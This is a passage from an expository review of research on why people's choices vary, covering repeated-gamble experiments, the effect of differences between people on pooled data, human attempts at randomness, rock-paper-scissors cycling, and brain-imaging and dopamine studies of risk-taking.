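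That correlation is between averages, which hide much individual variation. When each student's choices on each pair were considered separately, the estimated gap accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences in consistency. On the seven older pairs, it accounted for 8 per cent, and adding labels for hard and dominated pairs raised this to 25 per cent. Dominance explains some of the rise, since people are very consistent about a dominated option even when the gap is tiny. Twenty choices may also be too few to estimate a person's utility function well. But some pairs may be hard to compare for reasons other than closeness in value.

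### Do people get the mixture they want?

In the second part of the Zurich experiment, each student saw the 37 pairs again and for each one chose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two gambles. An urn with three balls for A and one for B gave a 75 per cent chance of A. The urns therefore offered the same mixtures that a student could have produced by varying four answers. If the students had varied their answers because they wanted a mixture, the urns they picked should match their earlier choices.

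The students picked a mixed urn in about a quarter of all cases. Students whose answers had varied more in the first part picked more mixed urns, and mixed urns were also more common for the pairs that had drawn more varied answers. But students picked a mixed urn 945 times, and its proportions matched their earlier answers in only 15 per cent of those cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that people's inconsistent answers produce the mixture they want.

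An exact match is a strict requirement, because the students did not know how many times each question would come up. If a student wants a 75 per cent chance of A and in effect draws a ball in her head each time, she will choose A exactly three times out of four only 42 per cent of the time. Across all the mixed urns that students picked, drawing in this way would have produced a match in about 40 per cent of cases, still far more than the actual 15 per cent. It would also have led the students to choose the same gamble all four times in about 25 per cent of these cases, but they had done so in 61 per cent. The reverse comparison also counts against the hypothesis, since about half the times that a student had varied between two gambles, she then picked an urn that contained only one of them.

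Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose that varied answers and mixed urns go together because weak preferences cause both. Someone who barely prefers A is more likely to change her answer by accident, and also has little to lose by leaving the decision to chance. In their second experiment, 225 people recruited online could choose one of two gambles or let a free coin toss decide between them. When the experimenters announced a tax that halved every payoff, and so shrank the gap between the gambles, the share of decisions left to the coin rose as predicted, but only from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent.

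The third experiment gave 221 people the seven older pairs, with the option of a coin toss that cost nothing, 10p, 30p or 50p. Participants chose the toss 11.9 per cent of the time when it was free and 4.5 per cent of the time when it cost money.

The 4.5 per cent is a share of all the opportunities to pay for a coin, so it can't be compared directly with the 29 per cent in Los Angeles, which is the share of people who paid at least once. The comparable figure in the third experiment is 25 per cent, as 165 of the 221 people never paid. In both studies, then, about a quarter of people sometimes paid to avoid choosing, and the newer data show that they did so rarely. People who took the coin more often were hardly more likely to vary their answers when there was no coin, as the correlation was only 0.07.

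### What each side can still claim

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues never asked the same question in a row, so the finding that 71 per cent of people vary their answers when asked that way still stands. They call it convincing evidence that people want to randomise when someone makes the possibility obvious. They add that announcing three repetitions may lead people to think they ought to vary. They also suggest that the second and third answers may have been fast because people had already read the gambles. Someone who consults her memory afresh for every answer could then be quick and still change her mind by chance.

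Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Applicants to some German university courses had to submit several rankings of the universities at the same time, although only one ranking would count. Nadja Dwenger and colleagues found that 14 per cent submitted contradictory rankings. Those applicants' tastes could hardly have changed between lists.

Agranov and Ortoleva's case is weaker for answers given far apart, which are the ones like Marta's mornings. They relied partly on the finding that the same people varied their answers whether the repetitions came in a row or were spaced out. Subjects whose answers to a question varied when it was repeated in a row were 35 percentage points more likely to have varied on it when the repetitions were spaced out. But among hard questions alone, the difference was only 14 points, so most of the association reflects the kind of question rather than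 the person.

The reasons people give also depend on the conditions. In the third experiment, where the repetitions were spaced out, most participants noticed them, and 84 per cent of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 described a change of heart and 10 described hedging. These reports are only suggestive, because people often cannot tell what caused their choices and make up a reason afterwards. The changes of heart could be whims, or they could be how people experience noisy evaluation.

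Strength of preference does not fully explain why people's answers vary either. When students in Zurich chose between 103 tokens and 98, the utility gap was tiny, but only 4 of the 103 students ever varied their choice. Marta's free five pence raised the same difficulty. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that it is a problem for models that add noise to the utility of each option, though not for models in which a person's risk aversion varies.

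### Differences between people that look like randomness

All these experiments recorded who gave each answer. Many studies report only what share of a group chose each option, which doesn't show whether each person's choices vary. If a group chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, everyone may be choosing A 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of the people may always choose A and the rest always choose B.

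*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) examined a related mistake using snack choices that John Clithero had collected from 31 people. Each person chose once between each pair of 17 snacks. In the pooled data, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent of the time. If all 31 people had the same utilities and chose by the logit rule, they would have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84 per cent of the time. A researcher might infer that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit snacks, as a cheap insurance plan is hard to compare with one that covers more.

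But the pattern does not require anybody to find the comparison difficult. Si gives a set of four fixed rankings that produces it almost exactly:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

The people in this table never change their minds. Most of them prefer KitKat to M&M's, but they disagree about fruit. The pooled data contain a cycle in which M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each 58 per cent of the time. People with different rankings can produce such a cycle as a group even if each person's ranking is transitive.

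Si then tested every set of three, four or five snacks. A model that gives everybody the same utilities and treats all pairs as equally hard to compare failed on 42 per cent of the sets of three and 99 per cent of the sets of five, because they broke the same rule as KitKat. When Si allowed utilities to differ between people, no set contradicted the model. The model's added flexibility does not guarantee this result, because with five snacks it can fit only about 5 per cent of randomly generated patterns. A model with the same utilities for everybody but varying difficulty can fit about 12 per cent of random patterns, yet it failed on 26 per cent of the real sets of five.

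This shows that differences between people are enough to explain the pooled data, but not that individuals choose consistently. With so few options, people who never vary and people who choose with some noise can produce the same pooled frequencies. In another part of Clithero's experiment, the same people said ten times for each snack whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people never changed their answer. Nine of these always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite order.

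Those 26 people never varied on two questions about familiar sweets, though some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Their answers were still much steadier than answers to hard gambles, on which people varied about half the time in only four repetitions. Many people presumably know whether they like M&M's, but few have a settled view on a gamble that pays 38 or 77 tokens.

### Practice

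People who are unsure what they want from a gamble might work it out by answering the same questions again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. They showed participants 15 menus of two, three or four gambles, five times each, without feedback. Nobody had to pick between gambles they could not compare, because participants could put off a choice at a small expected cost, though they rarely did.

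Participants became more consistent with practice. In the last round, 57.5 per cent made choices that fitted a ranking without ties, and 40 per cent made choices that fitted expected utility. Both shares were nearly double those in the first round. Participants also decided faster. Those who became consistent during the experiment scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who did not.

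A person's answers can fit a ranking within one round and still change from round to round. A stricter test is whether one ranking, with ties allowed, can account for all 75 of a person's decisions. About a quarter of the participants passed this test, and about half of these revealed at least one tie, so indifference can explain some changed answers. For the other three quarters, no single ranking fit all the decisions, even with ties. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that if economists counted every inconsistency as a tie, they would find indifference almost everywhere.

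Agranov and Ortoleva, by contrast, saw no sign that people were settling on an answer. Their subjects had already made 40 choices before the questions repeated in a row, and 71 per cent still varied their answers. But they knew that they were answering the same question again, and most who varied said that they meant to. Practice may help people discover which gamble they prefer without making them less willing to vary their answers.

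## Patterns inside choices that look random

Some decision noise may follow a fixed rule, as it would if Marta always took whichever tin was in front. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) gave people the same choice twice, without telling them, to find out how much of the noise was regular in this way.

### The same slot machines twice

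Eighty students at the University of Arizona each played about 150 short games with two slot machines. Each machine gave between 1 and 100 points per play, varying around an average that stayed the same throughout the game. In each game, one machine's average was higher than the other's by 4, 8, 12 or 20 points. The computer assigned the machine for the first four plays, with either two plays on each machine or one play on one and three on the other. The student then had either one free choice or six.

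Wang and Wilson analysed only the first free choice, because the instructed plays had fixed what each student knew about the machines by then. They left out 15 students who were not clearly better than chance at finding the better machine, though including them did not change the main results.

The games came in pairs, though the students didn't know this. Several minutes after one game, a student played another with the same four instructed plays and the same payouts. The average student completed about 65 pairs.

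Suppose the left machine pays 40 and then 60, and the right machine pays 55 and then 47. The right machine's average is one point higher, so a model that compares averages treats a choice of the left machine as noise. But a student who gives most weight to the latest payout will choose the left machine, and will choose it again when the same game is repeated.

If the payouts alone determine what a student does, she will choose the same machine in both games of every pair. If all the noise is new each time, her choices should differ in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs, as explained earlier, where p is the probability that she takes the machine with the lower average. For a student who takes that machine 20 per cent of the time, that is 32 per cent of pairs. Wang and Wilson calculated the rate separately for each payout difference and each pattern of instructed plays, then averaged the results.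 In every condition, the rate at which the students' choices actually differed was between the two predictions and significantly different from both.

To put a number on the two sources, they fitted a model in which a student compares the machines by

ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

and chooses the right-hand machine if ΔQ is positive. ΔR is the difference between the average payouts she has seen. ΔI records which machine she has tried less often, A is the value she puts on learning more about it, and b is any liking for one side of the screen. The last two terms are noise. In both games of a pair n_det has the same value, whereas n_ran is a new draw each time. More noise of either kind leads to more choices of the lower-paying machine, but only n_ran makes a student disagree with herself. The two rates together therefore allow an estimate of how large each kind of noise is.

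Wang and Wilson estimated that 14 per cent of the noise variance (95 per cent interval 5 to 29 per cent) comes from n_det, the part of the noise driven by the payouts.

### What the other 86 per cent can contain

The remaining 86 per cent of the variation did not repeat when the payouts did. It includes the effect of anything that differed between the two games, however regular that effect was. Wang and Wilson mention where students looked and whether they were fidgeting, but events in earlier games count too. A student who switched sides after every disappointing game would be following a strict rule, but the analysis would class her switching as random because the game before the repetition usually differed from the game before the original. True randomness therefore accounts for at most 86 per cent of the variation.

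The method also underestimates the variation caused by the payouts. When Wang and Wilson simulated players with known amounts of both kinds of noise, their analysis recovered the standard deviation of the random noise (n_ran) almost exactly, but only about 68 per cent of the standard deviation of the payout-driven noise (n_det). A rough correction for this would raise the payout-driven share from 14 to about 26 per cent. However, Wang and Wilson don't account for statistical uncertainty when they say that "at least" 14 per cent is payout-driven, because the interval extends down to 5 per cent.

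A person's earlier answers also influence their later ones in a regular way, which such an analysis counts as random. Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022) studied this influence in two tasks in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*. Thirty people tapped a key at what they judged to be intervals of a third of a second, one second or three seconds, about a thousand times if they finished. Another ten typed the names of animals as they came to mind, for up to an hour, and the researchers measured the pauses between names.

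If each error were independent, an interval that was too long would not help predict later ones. Researchers test for independence by splitting a series of answers into slow and fast waves and measuring the strength, or power, of each. Independent errors have equal power at every frequency f. If an answer depends on many earlier ones, the slow waves are stronger and power falls roughly as 1/f^α. Psychologists call this pattern 1/f noise when α is between 0.5 and 1.5, as it was for 21 of the 30 people who tapped and 9 of the 10 who named animals. The change from one answer to the next was usually small, but very large changes were more common than in a normal distribution.

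The standard versions of Thurstone's model and the logit rule assume that each choice involves new, independent noise. If Marta's taste for coffee fluctuated as people's sense of a second does, she would favour coffee for days at a time, sometimes stopping abruptly, and her flatmate could use her choices over the past week to predict what she would drink the next morning. But Zhu and colleagues did not ask anyone about preferences. In *Noise in Cognition*, a review by largely the same research group, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many of these findings are established only for estimates, not for choices between two options.

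### Trying to be random

People who try to be random leave a different kind of pattern. Someone who makes up a series of coin tosses usually switches between heads and tails too often. *Modeling the Overalternating Bias with an Asymmetric Entropy Measure* describes this as the basic finding of research on how people produce and judge random sequences. *The role of the working memory storage component* cites experiments in which people judged sequences that switched 60 to 70 per cent of the time to be more random than sequences that switched half the time, the average for a fair coin. Made-up sequences are also too balanced. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten tosses about a quarter of the time, and people produce that result more often, according to *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*.

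An observer can exploit these habits. If somebody switches between heads and tails 60 per cent of the time, a bet that the next answer will differ from the last wins 60 per cent of the time, even if both answers are equally common overall.

When people try to choose randomly among more than two options, they avoid repetition and move in small steps. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) compared people's random sequences with shuffled versions. In the first experiment, 1.5 per cent of answers repeated the previous one, against 4.3 per cent after shuffling, and 22 per cent were next to the previous value, against 7 per cent. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026), people who made up outcomes for gambles also repeated themselves less than expected.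 In one experiment, they repeated the previous outcome 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent if their answers had been independent.

How biased people appear depends on the measure used. Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, complained that researchers had used so many different conditions and definitions of randomness that few of their results could be compared. Three tosses of a fair coin show why the measure matters. Heads-heads and heads-tails each occur an average of 0.5 times. But a run of three heads contains heads-heads twice, so only three of the eight possible sequences contain heads-heads, while four contain heads-tails. Someone who has seen many short sequences will have seen heads-tails in more of them, and could reasonably consider it more typical. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* found that human sequences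 differ markedly from chance in how often such patterns occur on average, but are very similar to chance on other measures, such as whether a pattern appears at all within a short stretch.

One explanation for excessive switching is that people can hold only a few recent answers in memory and try to make each short stretch look balanced. If that limit were fixed, experience should not remove the bias, but in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, participants in one condition no longer switched too often after an experience phase, and their judgements of other sequences changed in the same way. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) asked students to type random sequences of two numbers. At first, every student's sequence differed measurably from random. After feedback on five or ten statistical measures, they learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable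 from a computer's random numbers on those measures. Other tests might still have found patterns.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors players have more reason to be random than students producing coin tosses in a laboratory, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Suppose a win is worth *a* points, a tie one point and a loss nothing. If Anna picks each action a third of the time, independently of earlier rounds, Ben's average payoff is (1 + *a* + 0)/3 whether he plays rock, paper or scissors, so he can't exploit her. Zhou (2016) explains in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* that when both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

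In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students at Zhejiang University play 300 rounds for money. The students were in groups of six, and a computer paired them anew each round. On average they played rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 and scissors 32, close to the equilibrium of one third each.

The order of their choices was much less random. Players who had just won were more likely to repeat their action than to change it. When a win paid at least twice as much as a tie, players who had just lost tended to switch to the action that would have won. For example, someone whose rock had lost to paper would most often play scissors next. Game theorists call this habit win-stay, lose-shift. A player who knows about it can exploit it by playing scissors against an opponent who has just won with paper.

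These habits also made whole groups cycle. A group would play slightly too much rock, then slightly too much paper, then slightly too much scissors, completing a cycle roughly every 35 rounds. To explain this, Wang and colleagues used a model in which each player responds only to whether she won, tied or lost the last round. For the groups in which a win was worth two points, the model predicts 0.026 cycles per round, and the groups averaged 0.027. The model's probabilities came from the same players, so the match shows that this rule can produce the cycle, but not that it would predict new players equally well. A model in which players respond only to their own last action predicts almost no cycling.

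### When variation pays

Randomising protects a player from being exploited but also stops her from exploiting anyone else. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth two points, a draw one and a loss none. If Ben always plays rock, Anna earns two points a round by playing paper and an average of only one by randomising. How unpredictable Anna should be therefore depends on how good Ben is at spotting patterns.

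The students' average earnings were slightly above the equilibrium level, but this doesn't show that their habits gave them an edge over opponents. When a win pays two points, the two players in a round always earn two points between them, whether somebody wins or they tie, so the average is one point each however they play. When a win pays more, tying less often raises the average for the players as a group.

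The usual examples of useful unpredictability come from sport and business. Sanborn and colleagues mention penalty kicks, and Chater's *Feel the Noise* mentions tennis shots and competition between firms. Game theory makes these examples plausible, but neither source includes data on whether less predictable players or firms win more often.

Chater also gives an example in which varying guesses makes people less accurate. When a coin comes up heads two thirds of the time, people asked to guess each toss typically guess heads about two thirds of the time. They are therefore right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or five times in nine, whereas guessing heads every time would make them right six times in nine. Varying the guesses has no benefit here, because there is no opponent to exploit a predictable guess, and people who already know the odds learn nothing by guessing tails.

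Varying one's choices can help even without an opponent, when there is something to learn. Suppose Marta tries two new cafés once each and happens to get a bad cup at the better one. If she always returns to the café with the better record, she may never learn that the other is better. Psychologists distinguish two ways of avoiding this. In directed exploration, a person deliberately favours the option she knows less about. In random exploration, noise in her decision sometimes leads her to choose an option that currently looks worse.

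Wang and Wilson's students did both. After trying one machine once and the other three times, they chose the machine they had tried less more often with six choices left than with one. After they had tried both machines twice, neither offered more information than the other, but they still chose the one with the lower average more often with six choices left. With six left, they also chose differently more often when a game was repeated, and n_det and n_ran both grew by similar proportions.

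That similarity is a clue to the mechanism. If a student gives payouts half as much weight, and her other preferences are halved too, the effect on her choices is the same as if both kinds of noise had doubled. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, reached a compatible conclusion by fitting a drift diffusion model to choices and response times in the same task. In that model, a student's choices can become more variable because she decides sooner, on less evidence, or because payouts affect the evidence less relative to the noise. They found that both changed when more choices remained, but that the weaker influence of payouts had by far the larger effect.

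People vary their choices more when exploring is worth more, as they should if variation is useful. But Wang and Wilson point out that the best choice is also harder to work out with six choices left, which could cause more errors. If so, students would vary more at the right moment because the problem was harder, not because variation was useful. Work in machine learning shows that well-tuned randomness can come close to the best possible performance in problems of this kind, but the slot-machine results do not show that the students' variation was well tuned or earned them more points.

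Sanborn and colleagues make a much broader claim for noise, proposing that the brain deals with uncertainty by sampling. It considers one hypothesis, tries a similar one, and moves to it if it is more probable, or sometimes even if it is less probable. Over many steps, this process visits each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, but people usually stop after a few steps, so their answers differ from one occasion to the next. Zhu and colleagues found that a version with several searches running in parallel fitted better than two alternatives for 28 of the 30 people who tapped intervals. A simpler version with one search was the best fit for 7 of the 10 people who named animals. They suggest that cognitive noise "may be a functional adaptation to dealing with a complex world".

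These fits are evidence about how people produce estimates now, not about whether natural selection favoured noise. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that noise is an unavoidable side effect of unreliable neurons. Zhou's calculation in evolutionary game theory also contains no evidence about human ancestors. It considers a hypothetical population of perfect randomisers in which a few members begin to favour one action. If a win is worth more than twice as much as a tie, these few score lower than the rest because they tie with each other too often, and they would die out if points were offspring. If a win is worth less than that, they score higher and would spread. To show that human variability evolved because it was useful, researchers would need evidence that inherited differences in variability affected survival or reproduction, which none of these studies provides.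 People may also learn useful unpredictability during their lives, as Neuringer's students did when they had feedback.

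## Brain measurements taken before and during a choice

When Wang and Wilson's students played the same slot-machine game twice, most of the noise in their choices did not repeat. Some of that noise may have come from the state of each student's brain when the game began. Neuroscientists look for such effects mainly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI).

Functional MRI measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more blood flows there and brings more oxygen than the cells use. Blood rich in oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that has lost it, and the scanner detects the difference. It measures small cubes of tissue, typically two or three millimetres wide, about once every two seconds, and the signal peaks roughly five seconds after the activity that caused it.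 Each cube contains many thousands of neurons, so a rise in the signal does not show which cells were active, or whether they were exciting or inhibiting their neighbours.

### Offers timed to the state of the midbrain

In *Endogenous fluctuations in the dopaminergic midbrain drive behavioral choice variability*, Chew, Hauser and colleagues (2019) waited for the brain to reach a certain state before asking a question, whereas in most scanner experiments researchers ask first and then see how the brain responds. They monitored a small part of the midbrain that contains the brain's largest group of dopamine neurons. Dopamine is a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, and it plays a part in reward and motivation.

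The 43 participants chose between a guaranteed sum and an even chance of winning £6, £9 or £12. The researchers had estimated each participant's indifference points beforehand and set the guaranteed sums around them. During the scan, a computer compared the two latest images of the midbrain region with those from the previous two minutes. An offer appeared as soon as activity fell below the 15th percentile or rose above the 85th. If neither happened within 55 seconds, the computer made an offer anyway, which occurred in 15 per cent of cases. Each participant had 90 offers, half during low activity and half during high activity, and the two sets of offers matched.

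People took the gamble 59.6 per cent of the time when activity was low and 56.2 per cent when it was high. Of the 43 people, 30 gambled more often when activity was low. With 45 offers in each state, the average difference is about one and a half gambles per person.

The shift did not depend detectably on how good the gamble was compared with the certain sum. The best-fitting model was the logit rule with a constant, κ, added to the utility gap. A higher κ means a stronger pull towards gambling whatever the amounts. Chew and colleagues found that κ was higher when activity was low, although the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.04). They found no change in the noise scale or in the participants' risk aversion. So in the low state people had a slightly greater inclination to gamble, which looks very much like a whim, but they did not choose more randomly.

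Low activity before an offer was also followed by a larger response to the offer. Chew and colleagues suggest that background activity may serve as a reference point, making a possible prize stand out more when that activity is low. But they acknowledge that the signal may partly come from other cells in the region, including some that inhibit dopamine neurons. In that case, a low signal could mean that the dopamine neurons were less inhibited.

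The choice cannot have caused the activity, because the activity came first. But the researchers waited for high and low activity instead of producing it, so drowsiness or a passing thought about an earlier gamble might have changed both the activity and the choice. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* (2022) cites evidence that activity before a choice can reflect mood or satiety, which depend on what has happened to the person. Activity that seems spontaneous to the experimenter may therefore have an earlier cause outside the laboratory.

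### Food choices and single neurons

If low midbrain activity makes immediate rewards more attractive, it should affect other temptations too. Skałbania, Tanajewski and colleagues analysed scans of 49 people who said they struggled to control their diet (*Pre-choice midbrain fluctuations affect self-control in food choice*, 2024). Each participant rated hundreds of foods for taste and healthiness, then chose repeatedly between a healthier food and a tastier one. Before each pair appeared, they had to memorise either one digit or seven. They chose the healthier food about 67 per cent of the time in both conditions.

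Midbrain activity was higher before healthier choices when participants were remembering one digit, but there was no association when they were remembering seven. The one-digit result is what one would expect if high activity weakens the pull of an immediate reward.

This is weak support for the reference-point explanation. Skałbania and colleagues formed their hypotheses after designing the experiment for another purpose, and they describe the study as exploratory. Trials were only two to six seconds apart, although they cite a recommendation of about 18 seconds to keep signals from overlapping. The "pre-choice" signal may therefore include traces of the previous trial, and participants were memorising digits while the scanner recorded it. The main analysis used each person's average activity before healthy and unhealthy choices, so it does not show how well the activity before one choice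 would have predicted that choice.

Researchers can measure background activity more directly in animals, by recording from individual neurons. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* (Funahashi, 2017) reviews experiments in which monkeys looked at one of several targets and got the same reward whichever they took, so they were picking, in Ullmann-Margalit's terms. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond most strongly to a target in a particular position. Just before the targets appeared, these neurons became briefly more active if the monkey was about to pick that position. Funahashi attributes this to irregular fluctuations in the neurons' spontaneous firing, which boost their response to the target and so bias the choice. That would explain how an animal picks between equally good options, but it doesn't show whether such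 fluctuations could overcome a clear preference.

### Drugs that change dopamine

Drug trials can test more directly whether dopamine affects choices, because researchers decide who takes the drug and compare it with a placebo. Many of these trials use levodopa (L-DOPA), which the brain converts into dopamine.

*Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity* (Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports an effect in healthy volunteers that closely resembles the midbrain result. Levodopa made people more inclined to gamble in general, without changing how their choices depended on the amounts at stake. Chew and colleagues cite evidence that a standard 150 mg dose increases risk-taking by only 5 per cent on average. The increase may also be limited to some kinds of gamble. In a trial described in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (2023),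 levodopa led people to gamble more for possible gains, but not when they could lose money.

Other trials, using a smaller dose, have had conflicting results. *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk* (Symmonds, Wright and colleagues, 2013) describes two placebo-controlled studies that gave people 100 mg and found no systematic change in their attitudes to risk. Each study had only 20 participants and could easily have missed an effect of a few per cent. But *Dopamine increases risky choice while D2 blockade shortens decision time* (2022) reports an effect in its title, from a trial that gave 30 volunteers the same dose of levodopa.

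Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) found in *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* that pramipexole, which imitates dopamine at certain receptors, also led healthy volunteers to make riskier choices in a lottery task. Drugs of this type can lead to pathological gambling in patients with Parkinson's disease. But pramipexole reduced the midbrain's response to unexpectedly large wins, whereas people in Chew and colleagues' experiment gambled more when the midbrain responded more strongly. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns prizes already won and the second concerns offers, but they show that risk-taking does not simply increase with dopamine.

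The drug trials provide good evidence that changing dopamine can change how much people gamble. But because a drug acts throughout the brain and for hours, they don't show that the brain's own dopamine fluctuations change gambling from one minute to the next. Experiments on rodents give more direct evidence. In one cited by Chew and colleagues, researchers used electrical stimulation to suppress the burst of dopamine just before a choice, and the animals became less willing to take risks.

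### Activity during inconsistent choices

Another approach is to look for brain activity during inconsistent choices. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned 33 people as they made 108 choices each. For each choice, participants picked a lottery from those shown along a line on a graph. One point on the line might offer an even chance of winning 45 or 10 tokens, and another an even chance of 60 or nothing. The slope and position of the line changed each time.

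Every participant made choices that no utility function could fit, but those choices were far from random. The median participant violated consistency 59 times, compared with about 4,570 times for simulated participants who chose at random.

Such totals don't show which choices were to blame, so Kurtz-David and colleagues devised a score for each one:

1. They found the utility function, from a standard family, that came closest to fitting all of a person's choices.
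2. For each choice, they calculated how much of the budget they could have taken away while still leaving her able to afford something as good as what she chose. If she could have done as well with nine tenths of the budget, she wasted a tenth.
3. They combined these figures into a total, then calculated the total again without one of the choices. The difference was that choice's contribution to her inconsistency.

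Activity rose with this score in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. These regions were also more active when the person chose a lottery that she valued more, according to her fitted utility function. The score had no detectable relation to activity in the ventral striatum, which is part of the reward system, or in the primary visual cortex.

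Brain regions involved in valuing options are more active when people choose inconsistently, even though patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex are less consistent than other people. Kurtz-David and colleagues explain this with a random utility model. Suppose tea is worth 4 to Marta on average and coffee 2, and both values occasionally jump upwards. She has coffee only when its value exceeds that of tea, which usually requires a large jump. Her inconsistent choices therefore tend to coincide with unusually high values, which would explain the greater activity. If this account is right, these choices are whims rather than mistakes, because she still picks the drink she values more at the time.

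The scans fit this explanation but do not establish it. The activity was recorded while people were choosing, so it could be either a response to a difficult decision or a cause of a bad one, although the association remained after the researchers controlled for measures of difficulty and confidence. A greater worry is that the score depends on the chosen family of utility functions. Someone with steady tastes that no function in the family can describe will appear inconsistent. When Kurtz-David and colleagues used two scores that assume no particular utility function, they found no region that tracked either one. They attribute this to a lack of variation in the scores, since nearly three quarters of the values on one of them were zero.

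### When the same amount of money looks different

People may also contradict themselves because they misjudge what is on offer. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 people, each scanned in two machines. Participants chose between a guaranteed 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55 per cent chance of a larger amount. They saw each amount as a cloud of one-franc coins for 0.6 seconds, too briefly to count most of the coins. They waited at least five seconds between the two clouds, so they had to compare an amount in memory with one on the screen.

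The researchers expected memory to be less precise than sight, and they assumed that people deal with imprecision as Bayesian statistics recommends. Someone unsure how many coins she saw should adjust her estimate towards the number she usually sees, and adjust it more when her memory is less precise. She will then overestimate small amounts and underestimate large ones.

Suppose that Marta is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about how much an option pays on average. Amounts in the experiment are typically about 20 francs. She sees the second amount exactly, but her memory of the first is imprecise, so she estimates it as

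estimate = 20^(1/4) × r^(3/4),

where r is the amount that she remembers. If she remembers 9 francs, her estimate is 11, and if she remembers 52, it is 41. The table shows what she does when r happens to equal the true amount. The gamble's value is 0.55 times the prize as she estimates it.

| Offer | Shown first | Certain sum, as she estimates it | Gamble's value, as she estimates it | Her choice |
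|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 francs, or 55% chance of 9 | Gamble | 5.00 | 6.04 | Gamble |
| 5 francs, or 55% chance of 9 | Certain sum | 7.07 | 4.95 | Certain sum |
| 28 francs, or 55% chance of 52 | Gamble | 28.00 | 22.52 | Certain sum |
| 28 francs, or 55% chance of 52 | Certain sum | 25.74 | 28.60 | Gamble |

An economist who saw only the choices Marta made when the gamble was shown first would conclude that she likes risk when the stakes are low and avoids it when they are high. If he saw only the choices she made when the certain sum was shown first, he would conclude the opposite, yet her attitude to risk is the same in all four rows. Her answers can also change when the offer and the order stay the same. For example, if she happens to remember the 52 coins as 75, she values the gamble at 29.64 francs and takes it.

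When the gamble came first, the real participants' choices changed in the same direction as Marta's. De Hollander and colleagues took the sure amount and the prize that participants found equally attractive, and report the chance of winning at which a risk-neutral person would also have been indifferent between them. A figure of 55 per cent is neutral, and a lower one indicates caution. The average was 58.0 per cent at the lowest stakes and 37.3 per cent at the highest. To give up a certain 5 francs, participants wanted a prize of about 8.60, while a risk-neutral person would have wanted 9.10. To give up a certain 28, they wanted about 75, while a risk-neutral person would have wanted 51.

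The evidence for caution at high stakes is stronger than the evidence for risk-seeking at low stakes. The 95 per cent interval for the lowest stakes runs from 48.2 to 67.3, which includes the neutral value of 55. But the order in which the options appeared made a difference at every level of stakes. A standard expected utility model can't explain this, since it makes the same prediction for both orders.

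In a second experiment, 58 people saw the amounts as ordinary numerals, and only the high-stakes half of the pattern clearly carried over. They were more cautious when the gamble came first, and increasingly so at higher stakes. The model's explanation also had weaker support, because the fits showed clearly more noise in the first amount for only 10 of the 58 people, and clearly more in the second for five.

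The scans linked misjudgement to the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that represents quantities. De Hollander and colleagues used activity there to estimate the first amount and how precisely the brain represented it. When the representation was less precise, people's choices depended less on the amounts. Their indifference points were also further from neutral, an average of 18.5 percentage points away compared with 16.7 when the representation was more precise.

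If this explanation is right, some apparent changes in people's taste for risk come from changes in how they estimate the amounts, not from whims. Marta wants as much money as possible on average throughout, and only her estimates vary. De Hollander and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a role for what people value.

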